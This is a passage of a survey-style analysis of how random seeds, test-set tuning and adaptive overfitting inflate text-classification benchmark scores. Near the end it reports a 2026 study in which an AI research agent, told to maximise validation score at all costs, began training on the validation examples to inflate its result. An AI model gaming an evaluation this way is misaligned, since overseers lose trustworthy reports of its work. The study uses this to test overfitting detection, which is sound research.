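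(The duplicates in DengueFilipino matter little here, since only 25 of its texts are used for training.)

Gzip with one neighbour still beats BERT on three of the four datasets, by 3 to 10 points, so the claim about scarce labels partly holds. But the linear classifier and word overlap both beat gzip on all four, the linear classifier by at least 12 points, so the advantage is not specific to compression. BERT's pretraining helps on English data. With five examples per class on AG News, its published score is 80.3%, while Opitz got 37.4% for gzip with one neighbour.

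On Kirundi with five examples per class, Jiang reports that gzip with random tie-breaking beats all the other methods, but Opitz got 27.7% for it, well below BERT's published 38.6%. The tie rule alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Random tie-breaking can at most halve an optimistic score, so the published optimistic score of 54.1% implies at least 27.1%, and 27.7% would mean that the two neighbours almost never both had the correct label. The two sets of runs probably used different training examples, which matters a great deal when there are only five per class.

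Word overlap also does slightly better than gzip when all the training texts are available, with a mean accuracy of 76.5% against 75.4% when both use one neighbour. This suggests that gzip mostly detects shared words. Gzip is also much slower. On AG News with 100 examples per class, Opitz's program took 245 seconds to classify the test set with gzip and 8 seconds with word overlap. On the full datasets, Jiang and colleagues' gzip classifier took half an hour for AG News and six days for YahooAnswers on an eight-core processor.

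Neither gzip nor the linear classifier suits tasks where topic words reveal little. On Twitter messages labelled positive or negative, where guessing gets 50%, gzip reached 55.9% with 1,000 examples per class, and the linear classifier reached 69.2%. Jiang and colleagues had advised using gzip only for topic classification.

In *An Enhancement of Jiang, Z., et al.s Compression-Based Classification Algorithm*, Benavides, Masapol and colleagues (2025) compress the individual words extracted from a news article instead of the whole text, which brings the method closer to a bag-of-words.

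## Random seeds: how large a gain chance can produce

Gzip's scores were too high because of an error in the scoring code, which anyone who read the code could find. A neural network's score can be too high even when the code is correct, because training is partly random and the researcher may report a lucky run.

### What a seed controls

A program takes its random numbers from a generator, and the seed sets where the generator starts. When a researcher trains a neural classifier, these numbers determine

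- the starting weights. A network trained from scratch starts with random weights throughout. In fine-tuning, only the new final layer, which turns the pretrained model's output into class scores, starts at random.
- the order of the training texts. The program adjusts the weights after each small batch of texts, so a different order leads to different weights.
- dropout, the random switching-off of units that Galke and Scherp also used in their wide MLP.

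The same seed should give the same model, but *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) points out that the software library TensorFlow has a history of producing different results from the same seed, especially on graphics processors.

### A small network trained many times

Zhang and Wallace (2015), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the effect of chance on a popular sentence classifier. The network slides 300 filters, each covering three, four or five consecutive words, over a sentence. It keeps each filter's strongest response and classifies the sentence from those 300 numbers.

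Papers on such networks usually gave a single average from ten-fold cross-validation, in which researchers split the data into ten parts and test on each part after training on the other nine. Zhang and Wallace ran this procedure 100 times on each of nine datasets, keeping the split and all settings the same so that only the random elements of training differed. The table shows four of the datasets, with the best of three SVMs for comparison.

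| Dataset | Lowest of 100 averages | Mean | Highest | Best SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 80.69 | 81.24 | 81.56 | 79.67 |
| CR (customer reviews) | 82.95 | 83.92 | 84.56 | 81.31 |
| TREC (types of question) | 91.15 | 91.54 | 91.92 | 87.95 |
| MPQA (opinions) | 88.84 | 89.32 | 89.73 | 89.70 |

On MR, CR and TREC, even the network's lowest-scoring repetition beats the SVM. On MPQA, the network scores below the SVM on average, but its highest-scoring repetition is ahead by 0.03 points.

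Each of these averages covers ten trained models, which removes most of the variation in single-model scores. The highest and lowest of 100 normal draws are about five standard deviations apart, so the 0.87-point range on MR implies a standard deviation of 0.17 points for the ten-model average. If the ten models vary independently, the score of a single model tested on one tenth of the data has a standard deviation √10 times as large, or about 0.55 points.

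### Luck that passes a significance test

In sequence tagging, a system labels every word of a sentence, for example to mark the names of people and places. In 2016 Ma and Hovy reported an F1 of 91.21 on a standard set of English news and concluded that their tagger was significantly better than one by Lample and colleagues, which had scored 90.94. Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, reran both programs, changing only the seed.

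| System | Published F1 | Seeds tried | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 |

The system with the lower published score had the higher median. None of the 86 reruns of Ma and Hovy's system reached its published score, while the published score of Lample and colleagues' system was well within the range of its reruns. Neither system's design explains much of its lead, since Reimers and Gurevych found that the two main approaches performed about equally well when all other settings were the same.

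In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) tested how often a standard significance test declares a difference between two identical methods. For each of seven tagging tasks, they trained the same network 100,000 times with different seeds and randomly divided the models between two imaginary methods, A and B. They then applied the significance test to pairs of models, using their test-set results. A sound procedure should declare a difference in about 5% of the pairs.

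With one model from each side, the test found a significant difference in 11% to 34% of the pairs, depending on the task. Picking the best of 50 models from each side on the validation set, as careful researchers do, lowered the range only to 9% to 29%. For English names, picking from 100 models per side instead of 50 lowered the rate only from 22% to 21%.

The significance test correctly checks whether one trained model would beat another on new sentences. Often it would, because one of the two runs ended with better weights, but this doesn't show that the method behind it is better. When Reimers and Gurevych instead compared 25 scores from each side, they found a significant difference in 4.6% to 5.2% of cases, close to the 5% expected when both sides use the same method.

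The two researchers also found that validation scores predicted test scores poorly. For the Lample tagger, the rank correlation between validation and test scores across seeds was only 0.23. The run with the best validation score had a test score of 90.31, near the bottom of the range, and the run with the second-best validation score had 91.00.

### Fine-tuning BERT 2,100 times

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) did a similar experiment with the large version of BERT. They used four classification tasks from GLUE, a collection of English-language tests. The tasks are to decide whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), and whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (SST).

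Only the final layer started with random weights, and it had 2,048 of the model's roughly 340 million weights. Dodge and colleagues used one seed for these weights and another for the order of the training data. They ran every combination of 25 seeds of each kind on RTE, MRPC and CoLA, which gave 625 runs per task, and of 15 seeds of each kind on SST. All other settings stayed the same. The validation scores below are accuracy for RTE and SST, the average of accuracy and F1 for MRPC, and a correlation coefficient times 100 for CoLA. XLNet, like RoBERTa, is a successor of BERT that was pretrained on more text.

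| Task | Training examples | Validation examples | Run-to-run standard deviation | BERT, best earlier score | BERT, best seeds | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 277 | 6.9 | 70.4 | 77.3 | 83.8 | 86.6 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 409 | 6.1 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 89.2 | 90.9 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 1,043 | 10.1 | 62.1 | 67.6 | 63.6 | 68.0 |
| SST | 67,000 | 873 | 0.3 | 93.2 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 96.4 |

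Choosing the best seeds moved BERT ahead of RoBERTa on MRPC and ahead of XLNet on CoLA. This does not show that BERT is the better model, because RoBERTa and XLNet did not also get hundreds of tries. Even with the best seeds, BERT remained 9 points behind RoBERTa on RTE.

Much of the 7-point gain on RTE may not carry over to new sentences. With 277 validation examples, a score of 70% has a standard error of 2.8 points. If all 625 models had a true accuracy of exactly 70% and made independent errors, the best would score about 78.5%. If they agreed on 85% of the examples, the best would score about 75%.

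On SST, seeds explain less of the gain. The standard deviation was 0.28 points, so the best of 225 runs should score about 0.8 points above the average run, but the gain over the best earlier score was 1.9 points. Some of the remaining gain may come from testing each model many times during training and keeping its best result. Dodge and colleagues found that this raises the expected best score.

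Starting weights and data order mattered about equally. On RTE, the standard deviation was 6.6 to 6.7 points when only one of them varied and 6.9 when both did. Some starting weights also seemed to work well across tasks. The same set was best on RTE and CoLA, second on MRPC and third on SST.

Dodge and colleagues also report that the best and worst seeds differ significantly on every task. But they picked these seeds after seeing the scores, which makes a difference look more significant than it is. After a correction for the 300 possible pairs among 25 seeds, only two of their eight comparisons, starting weights on MRPC and data order on SST, are still significant.

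### Why some runs fail completely

The large standard deviations on RTE, MRPC and CoLA came partly from runs that did no better than always guessing the most common label. Researchers attributed these failures to training sets that were too small or to catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning destroys what the model learned in pretraining.

In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested whether small training sets or forgetting explained failed runs of BERT-large. When they cut three training sets to 1,000 examples, many more runs failed. But the failures almost disappeared when they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as on the full set, which showed that the cause was too few steps rather than too few examples. Forgetting did occur in the failed runs, but these runs had not learned the new task either, and their error on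 the training data stayed at the level of guessing. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the training procedure had broken down. Hardly any of the error signal reached the lower layers of the network, so only the top layers changed.

Much of the trouble came from one missing line in a formula. BERT's training program uses an algorithm called Adam, which keeps a running average of the gradient (the direction in which to move the weights) and another of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of each step. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first, but the second takes much longer to catch up, so the early steps are too large. The original version of Adam corrects this by multiplying the learning rate at step t by

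√(1 − 0.999^t) / (1 − 0.9^t).

With default settings, Adam's bias correction multiplies the step size by 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. The original BERT code omits this correction, so its steps were about 6.5 times too large at step 10 and more than 3 times too large at step 100. On a large dataset, these early steps are a small part of training. On RTE, three passes over the data take only about 470 steps, so the steps are too large throughout.

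Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, independently found the same omission in several widely used software libraries. They trained 50 models per task with and without the correction. Without it, 48% of the RTE runs scored below 55%, close to guessing. The correction greatly reduced the variation between runs.

Mosbach and colleagues recommended restoring the correction and training for 20 passes instead of three. The table compares this recipe with the standard one over 25 seeds, again on validation data. MRPC scores here are F1.

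| Task | Standard recipe: mean | Standard deviation | Best seed | New recipe: mean | Standard deviation | Best seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 2.7 | 71.1 |
| MRPC | 84.0 | 3.9 | 91.2 | 90.3 | 0.8 | 91.7 |
| CoLA | 45.6 | 25.6 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 1.8 | 65.3 |

On CoLA, the new recipe raised the mean score by 16.5 points but the best score by only 0.7. Reporting only the best seed would have hidden how unreliable the standard recipe was.

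Even after the fix, the best of ten runs with different seeds on RTE would be about 4 points above the mean, because models that fit the training data equally well still differ on new examples.

Zhang and colleagues found another cause. BERT's top layers are specialised for the pretraining task and make a poor starting point for other tasks. Resetting them to random weights raised the average RTE test score from 69.5 to 72.6 and cut the standard deviation from 2.5 to 1.6. Longer training produced much of the same improvement.

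These failures affect BERT-large on small datasets. Mosbach and colleagues saw no such instability in the smaller BERT-base, the version used in the comparisons with graph networks.

### Seeds in pretraining

Fine-tuning experiments usually start from the same downloaded copy of BERT, which came from one random pretraining run. To measure the effect of that run, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained BERT-base 25 times with different starting weights and data orders for *The MultiBERTs* (2021). Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, so few other groups could repeat the experiment. The team released all 25 models.

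Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each model five times on eight GLUE tasks and averaged the scores. The original BERT scored within the range of the 25 retrained models on most tasks, but it beat all of them on QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates. Slight differences in the training set-up may explain some of this, so it is unclear whether the original was lucky. A paper that tests only the public copy measures that copy's performance, and another run of the same pretraining might do better or worse.

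The pretraining seed can affect a model's other properties much more than its accuracy. Sellam and colleagues used 25 models pretrained with different seeds to work out what pronouns refer to, and tested how strongly the results relied on gender stereotypes about occupations. Accuracy was steady across the models, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points, but the measure of bias, a correlation that would be 0 without stereotyping, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

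They also proposed a statistical test, the Multi-Bootstrap, that accounts for chance in both the seeds and the test examples. It repeatedly draws random samples of the seeds and the examples, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the average score each time. In one comparison of two ways to reduce the bias, the p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the examples, and 0.132 when they resampled both, so the data did not show that either way was better.

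### Best of ten against a mean

Repeated runs by Scherp and colleagues suggest that a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.5 points is realistic for BERT-base on a topic dataset. Suppose two researchers use the same classifier, whose accuracy has this standard deviation and averages 80% over all seeds. One reports the mean over many seeds, while the other trains ten models and reports the highest test score.

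The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the second researcher reports about 80.8% and the method appears 0.8 points better. The best of ten beats the mean by at least half a point in 82% of cases and falls below it only about once in a thousand. For comparison, ConTextING led the better-tuned RoBERTa on MR by 0.7 points.

If the second researcher picks the seed by its validation score, the expected lead is

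r × 1.54 × 0.5 points,

where r is the correlation between validation and test scores across seeds. (This assumes that both scores are roughly normally distributed.) With the 0.23 that Reimers and Gurevych measured for the Lample tagger, the lead shrinks to about 0.2 points. In their seven later tasks, the correlation was between −0.02 and 0.42, which would give at most 0.3 points. This smaller lead is a real advantage of the chosen model on new texts, but it still says nothing about the method, since the other researcher could have gained as much by trying ten seeds.

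Some newer experiments vary the seed together with other settings. When Fregonara and colleagues fine-tuned eight pretrained models with 12 to 142 million weights on RTE, MRPC and CoLA, they drew a new seed, learning rate, number of training passes and other settings for every version. Their results therefore include the seed's effect, but its size cannot be separated from that of the other settings. They also cite a 2021 study in which Picard tested up to 10,000 seeds on image benchmarks and found that the average variation was low but unusually good or bad seeds were easy to find.

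### When choosing a seed is legitimate

Bethard argues that the seed is a hyperparameter, like the learning rate, and that researchers should tune it on validation data. Someone who needs one good spam filter has good reason to train ten with different seeds and keep the best. Researchers can also legitimately combine models from several seeds by letting them vote, or report how much a method's scores depend on the seed.

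Bethard considers two other uses of random seeds risky. One is training with a single fixed seed, which probably understates what the method can do and does not guarantee that others will get the same result. The other is comparing two methods by varying only the seed, which covers a small and unrepresentative part of the models each method can produce.

To see how common these uses are, Bethard searched the ACL Anthology in June 2021 for papers that mention both "random seed" and "neural network", and read 85 of them. Risky uses of seeds appeared in 48 (56%), split evenly between a fixed seed and comparisons that varied only the seed. The other 37 used seeds to select a model, build an ensemble or measure sensitivity. The share of risky uses did not clearly fall between 2015 and 2021. The true share may be higher, because the search missed papers that never mention a seed, many of which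 probably used a single one.

Reimers and Gurevych recommend something close to the second of these "risky" uses: they want researchers to compare the scores of many seeds. Bethard wants researchers to tune the seed for each method and then test whether the best model from each differs significantly. But that procedure found differences between identical taggers in 9% to 29% of cases. A user can choose between two finished models with Bethard's test, but a claim that one method is better than another has to hold when someone else trains the models again. That person will not benefit from a lucky seed, but probably will from a good learning rate.

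Bethard is right, however, that repeating a run with new seeds does not reveal bad settings, such as the learning rate that lowered BERT's score on Ohsumed by 2 points. A badly tuned baseline can have a low score that barely changes from seed to seed, and a researcher could mistake that consistency for reliability.

Choosing a seed on validation data also misleads when the reported score comes from the same data, because the full 0.8-point lead in the example above returns. GLUE keeps its test labels private, so papers often report validation scores. Fregonara and colleagues note that BERT's developers restarted training several times on the smaller GLUE tasks and kept the model with the best validation score.

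Trying more seeds does not necessarily raise the test score. Zhang and colleagues simulated choosing a seed on validation data by repeatedly drawing from their 50 trained models. The expected test score rose at first and then fell as the number of draws increased, so they recommend trying five or ten seeds. The fall may be partly specific to those 50 models, since the RTE validation set had only about 140 examples and a few models with lucky validation scores could dominate the selection.

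Reimers and Gurevych recommend a validation set about as large as the test set. By that standard, Yao and colleagues' validation set for MR, a fifth the size of the test set, is far too small.

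## Tuning on the test set: how much inflation experiments find

Test-tuning means choosing hyperparameters, checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) or seeds by their score on the test set. Textbooks forbid it, but researchers still do it, often because a benchmark has only one labelled set besides the training data.

### One labelled set for tuning and reporting

GLUE keeps its test labels private, so a researcher who wants a quick score has to use the validation set. Fregonara and colleagues document that BERT's developers searched for the model that did best on that set. RoBERTa's developers kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and reported its score on the same sentences. Choosing a model on the validation set does no harm if the reported score then comes from the private test set, but reporting the score from the validation set itself gives a test-tuned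 score, even though the data are called a validation set.

Image researchers treat ImageNet the same way. The official example code for PyTorch, a widely used software library, scores the model on the validation images after every pass over the training data and keeps the best checkpoint. The released code for three well-known image models labels the validation score "test" in its output.

### Thirty configurations and two ways to choose

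Fregonara and colleagues tested how tuning every model in a comparison on the test set affects scores and rankings. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks: the GLUE tasks RTE, MRPC and CoLA, the image benchmark CIFAR-10, and MNIST-1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals for controlled experiments. They compared eight models on each benchmark, with 30 runs per model.

1. Pool the public labelled examples and draw a training set from them at random, with replacement, until it is as large as the pool. About 37% of the examples never come up. Half of these become the validation set and half the test set.
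2. Draw 30 configurations at random. Each has its own learning rate, number of training passes (2 to 10), random seed and two further training settings.
3. Fine-tune the pretrained model once with each configuration, and record its accuracy on both sets.
4. Find the configuration with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, and compare their test scores.

Validation-tuning and test-tuning choose from the same 30 trained models, so only the selection rule differs. Test-tuning reports the highest of the 30 test scores, so its gain over validation-tuning can't be negative. The validation and test sets are random halves of the same leftover examples, so the two rules should pick equally good models on average. The average gain is therefore the average amount by which a test-tuned score overstates the model's true accuracy.

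### How much the scores rose

The table gives the gains in points. The last column is the run-to-run standard deviation of the validation-tuned models' test scores, averaged over the eight models.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Gain, lowest to highest of eight models | Average gain | Run-to-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.80 | 2.26 |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.28 | 1.34 |
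| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.13 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

On the text tasks, tuning on the test set added between 0.2 and 2.8 points, and less where the test set was larger. If 30 versions of a classifier are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best version's score is expected to be inflated by 2.04 standard errors. That would be about 4.1 points on RTE, 2.7 on MRPC and 1.8 on CoLA, and the measured gains were between a third and a half of these amounts. If the same proportion held for 30 versions of a classifier on MR, tuning on the test set would add 0.5 to 0.7 points instead of the expected 1.4.

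The choice of random seed explains only part of the gain. Fregonara and colleagues estimated that, on the text tasks, the learning rate accounted for 24% to 32% of the total gain and the seed for 18% to 23%.

On 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, the average gain was smaller than one run-to-run standard deviation. The exceptions were four models on MRPC and DistilBERT on RTE. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the inflation is comparable to the variation from rerunning the experiment. This holds for a single run, but averaging over repeated runs reduces random variation without reducing the bias from test-tuning. The average of 30 runs on RTE has a standard error of about 0.4 points, while the inflation is still 1.8 points.

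The standard deviations are also large because every run drew a new test set. On RTE, sampling error alone accounts for about 2 points. Comparisons of methods on one fixed test set are less noisy.

The official GLUE validation sets are smaller than the test sets in this experiment, with 277 examples for RTE. If inflation is proportional to sampling error, tuning and reporting on them would inflate scores by roughly a third more than the table shows, or about 2.4 points on RTE.

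### What happened to the rankings

Fregonara and colleagues then made an unfair comparison, in which they tuned one model on the test set while the other seven kept their validation-tuned scores. They repeated this for each model in turn. In 18 of 40 cases, including 14 of the 24 on text tasks, the test-tuned model overtook at least one other model.

Unfairly tuning only one of two models on the test set could change which one scored higher. On RTE, RoBERTa led a small version of DeBERTa by 73.6% to 73.1% when both were tuned on validation data, but tuning only DeBERTa on the test set raised its score to 74.7%. On MRPC, DeBERTa led by 86.2% to 86.0% with validation tuning, but tuning only RoBERTa on the test set raised its score to 87.1%.

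Tuning all eight models on the test set moved a model up a place in only 2 of 40 cases. ELECTRA-small passed MobileBERT on MRPC, and DistilBERT passed XLNet on CoLA. When tuned on the validation set, the models in these pairs were only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart, far less than the run-to-run standard deviation. The top model stayed the same on every benchmark.

These rankings use averages over 30 runs, but most papers have only one data split. In a single run on a text task, tuning every model on the test set instead of the validation set reversed the order of, on average, 2.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs that the eight models form. Two validation-tuned runs on different random splits ordered 4.0 to 7.2 pairs differently, twice as many, so the choice of test examples changed the order more than test-tuning did.

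### Limits of the experiment

The main limitation of the experiment is its use of random search. Fregonara and colleagues drew all 30 configurations without looking at any results, so the test set could influence the final model only by determining which of the 30 won, a choice that carries less than five bits of information. A researcher who checks the test score every evening and changes the model the next morning gives the test set much more influence, because each result shapes the next attempt. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that such manual tuning, or automated methods that learn from earlier trials, could produce larger gains. They chose random search because the evidence they had of test-tuning in published work was of this kind. But that evidence comes mostly from released code, which often contains no record of manual tuning.

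Every model also had the same number of tries. If two teams tune equally good classifiers on MR's test set, but one tries 30 versions and the other tries five, the first team can expect to score up to 0.6 points higher.

The models' scores were also fairly far apart, ranging from 59% to 74% on RTE, so a uniform rise of a point or two left most of the ranking unchanged. Scores on the older text datasets are often much closer together. The experiment included none of those datasets and no text task with many classes or long documents.

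Tuning on a validation set can also hurt performance on new data. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), Schneider, Bischl and Feurer reanalysed previous tuning experiments to see how often a search ends on a configuration that does worse on new data than one it had selected earlier. This did not happen in about 60% of the runs. In the rest, the drop in performance was usually small, but occasionally so large that the default settings would have done better.

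### Rebuilt test sets for images

Tuning once on a test set differs from years of research on it, in which thousands of teams build on whichever earlier models scored best. The resulting inflation in test scores is called adaptive overfitting, and measuring it requires fresh data of the same kind.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test data by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection behind the original dataset, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photos uploaded to Flickr in a similar period to the originals, and paid workers labelled them.

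They split each model's drop in accuracy into three parts:

- The adaptivity gap is the amount by which the original test score overstates the model's accuracy on images of the original kind. Test-tuning and adaptive overfitting produce this gap.
- The distribution gap is the difference between the model's true accuracy on the original kind of image and on the new kind.
- The rest is sampling error in the new score, at most about 1 point with 10,000 images.

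One model's scores cannot show whether a drop comes from adaptive overfitting or from a difference in the images, so Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. Later models lost the least accuracy on new images, whereas adaptive overfitting should make them lose the most, because they had more opportunity to adapt to the test set. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method that does not use deep learning fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. On lines fitted through each dataset's models, each extra point on the old test set went with 1.69 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new images, which points to a difference in the images as the cause.

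The argument rules out inflation that grows from one generation of models to the next. It is weaker evidence against inflation that is the same for every model, which is roughly what Fregonara and colleagues found when they tuned all their models on the test set. A uniform excess of 0.1 or 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 would be hard to notice beside drops of 3 to 15 points. The top ImageNet models also changed order on the new images. The best fell to third place and the fourth-best rose to first, although both scored 72.2%.

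Fregonara and colleagues checked their result on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set. The validation-tuned configurations averaged 86.16% there and the test-tuned ones 86.12%, so the gain from test-tuning had disappeared.

Nobody seems to have rebuilt the test set of MR, Ohsumed, IMDB or the other standard text classification datasets in this way. The nearest case may be SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles. In 2020 John Miller and colleagues collected a new test set for it from Wikipedia and found no sign of adaptive overfitting. But the task in SQuAD is to find an answer within a passage, not to assign a label.

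### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle's competitions offer fresh test data without anyone having to rebuild a dataset. The platform usually splits a test set at random into public and private parts and gives entrants all the examples without labels. Entrants submit predictions for every example but see only their public score until the competition ends. The private score then serves as a check on the public one.

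*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, 34 of which were scored by accuracy. In most of these 34, public and private accuracy differed by less than 2 points on average, and either was about equally likely to be higher. Five competitions had larger gaps, and each had either a very small test set or a split that was not truly random.

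They also looked for adaptation among the best submissions, where it should be strongest. In two of the four most popular accuracy competitions, the public and private scores of the top tenth of submissions differed by about 1 point, and in one of the two the public score was higher. They used a statistical test to compare each gap with what a random split of that submission's mistakes would produce. Larger gaps than expected were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first attempt, which is the pattern adaptive overfitting would produce. But with tens or hundreds of thousands of test examples, the statistical test can detect gaps too small to matter in practice.

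*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, describes its team as "deeply surprised" by the result.

The Kaggle competitions are only modest evidence about text classification because, judging by their names, only about ten of the 120 involved it. Their tasks included detecting spam, finding duplicate questions and identifying the author of a horror story. One of the two competitions on sentiment in reviews was among the five outliers, and it had 500 test texts.

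The study also suggests using at least about 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting. Of the six datasets that recur in text classification research, only IMDB has a test set that large. Kaggle also keeps its test labels secret, whereas researchers who use MR or Ohsumed have the labels and can study individual mistakes.

### Similar models

One explanation for such mild effects is the similarity of competing models, which lowers the inflation of the best score.

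Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that 27.8% of the images were classified correctly by every model and 4.7% by none. These images, about a third of the total, could not affect the models' ranking. Twenty randomly chosen designs from an automated search on CIFAR-10 were even more similar. Their average accuracy was 96.8%, and two of them were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of the images, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. By the formula for similar models, this much agreement reduces the inflation of the best score to about 64% of what independent errors would give.

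Similarity between models could also explain the small gains on text. If the 30 versions of a model on RTE were equally accurate, they would have to agree on about 92% of the examples to produce an average gain of only 1.8 points. That is plausible for versions of one pretrained model, but they also differed in true accuracy, which lowers the inflation too. Fregonara and colleagues did not report how often their models agreed, so the two causes cannot be separated. Mania and colleagues left open whether similarity is as high outside image classification.

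Mania and colleagues also cite work by Feldman and others indicating that a test set is harder to overfit when it has more classes. If so, MR and IMDB have the least protection of this kind, because they have only two classes each.

### Short descriptions

Another explanation is that a successful method takes few instructions to describe. If someone who knows nothing about the test set could rebuild a model from a k-bit description, the model must be one of at most 2^k candidates, because there are only that many such descriptions. The largest error among that many scores on n test examples is roughly proportional to √(k/n), however many experiments the researchers ran.

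Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, made this idea usable by defining who reads the description. Their reader is an imaginary expert who knew everything in the field when the test set was created and has slept ever since. The description can simply say "train with momentum 0.9", because momentum, a standard training technique, is older than ImageNet. It must explain batch normalization in full, because researchers invented that technique later and may have adopted it partly because it raised scores on the benchmark. It can leave out the millions of trained weights, because the expert can retrain the model from new random starting weights.

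Arora and Zhang wrote English descriptions of two well-known ImageNet models, counting one bit per character. Their description of ResNet-152 took 426 bits if an expert reading it already knew AlexNet, an influential 2012 model, and 729 bits otherwise. The right label was missing from ResNet-152's five best guesses on 4.49% of the test images. With 95% confidence, the true rate of such errors was at most 7.39% using the shorter description and 8.49% using the longer one.

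These limits are informative for ImageNet because it has 50,000 evaluation images. Suppose a text classifier had an error rate of 23% on MR and a description of 426 bits. With MR's 3,554 test sentences, the same formula guarantees only that its true error rate is below about 44%, when guessing would give 50%. Pretrained models would also need longer descriptions. For an expert who knew only research published before IMDB's release in 2011, the description would have to explain how to build and pretrain BERT before it could explain how to fine-tune it. The description-length argument may still be the right explanation for text, but its guarantee is far too weak to show that a lead of one or two points is real.

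### A test with AI research agents

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested the description-length argument directly using AI agents, because a fresh copy of an agent has no memory of earlier test results, which a human researcher cannot forget. One agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus, improved a model step by step while seeing its score on validation data. A second agent summarised the winning method in at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third received only this summary and the training data, and tried to build an equally good model. If the first agent's gains had depended on quirks of the validation data, the third agent should have been unable to reproduce them from so short a summary.

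They ran the experiment on eight datasets. With either summary length, the third agent came within a relative 5% of the first agent's validation result at 38 of 41 points where the first agent had improved its best model. The three failures were on image tasks.

One of the eight tasks was SST, the film-review task from GLUE. A summary for this task specified fine-tuning DistilBERT with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, batches of 32 texts and two other standard settings. The third agent matched the first at all four points. But an agent given a blank summary reached 91.1%, and the best SST accuracy in the paper, from a related experiment, is 94.3%. If the first agent's final score was close to that, the blank summary would also have passed the 5% test. On this task, the experiment shows little about whether the short summary preserved the gains from the search.

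For SST, Bertran and colleagues list 20,000 validation texts and another 20,000 for the final check, but GLUE's validation set for SST has fewer than 900. If the extra texts came from the training set, many of the validation and final-check texts would be fragments of the same sentences, so a method that overfitted the validation texts could also do well on the final check.

In the related experiment, the first agent was told only whether each new model had beaten its best so far. It did as well as with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. This suggests that a validation set is often useful for showing which broad choices help, rather than for showing small differences between scores.

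Bertran and colleagues also deliberately induced overfitting. They gave the first agent direct access to the validation examples and told it to maximise the validation score at all costs, and it began to train on those examples. Its validation result was more than 10% better than its result on fresh data at 38 of 102 points. At all 38, an agent with a 128-token summary failed to match the inflated score. It also fell short at 6 of the 64 other points, so the method wrongly flagged overfitting in 9% of those cases.

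The method therefore detects gross overfitting well but would miss the inflation typical of test-tuning. Even the largest gain that Fregonara and colleagues measured, 2.81 points for DistilBERT on RTE, is below the 5% threshold in relative terms. Bertran and colleagues also caution that an agent may have seen the benchmark data in its own pretraining, which would give it information that did not come through the short summary.

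### When only one side tunes on test data

None of these explanations makes it fair to compare a method tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data, because the inflation, even if small, raises only the first method's score.

Tuning on the test set is just as likely to produce a falsely significant result when the models are similar. Suppose two methods are equally accurate, and one team reports the best test score of 30 versions while the other reports a single version chosen without the test set. If every pair of these models agrees on a share s of the n test texts, the expected lead of the first team is 2.04 × √((1 − s)/(2n)). The standard error of the difference between two such models is √((1 − s)/n), so the expected lead is 1.44 standard errors whatever the value of s. More similar models produce a smaller false lead, but a smaller lead is also enough to be significant.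 With a standard significance test on the paired answers, the tuned method would come out significantly better in about a quarter of such comparisons, instead of the 2.5% expected without tuning.

A short description of the method does not prevent this inflation. Choosing one of 30 prepared versions by test score adds less than five bits to the description, so the winning version's description can be as short as any other. Another researcher could follow it and build a model as good as a rival model, but its test-set lead over that rival would vanish on new texts.

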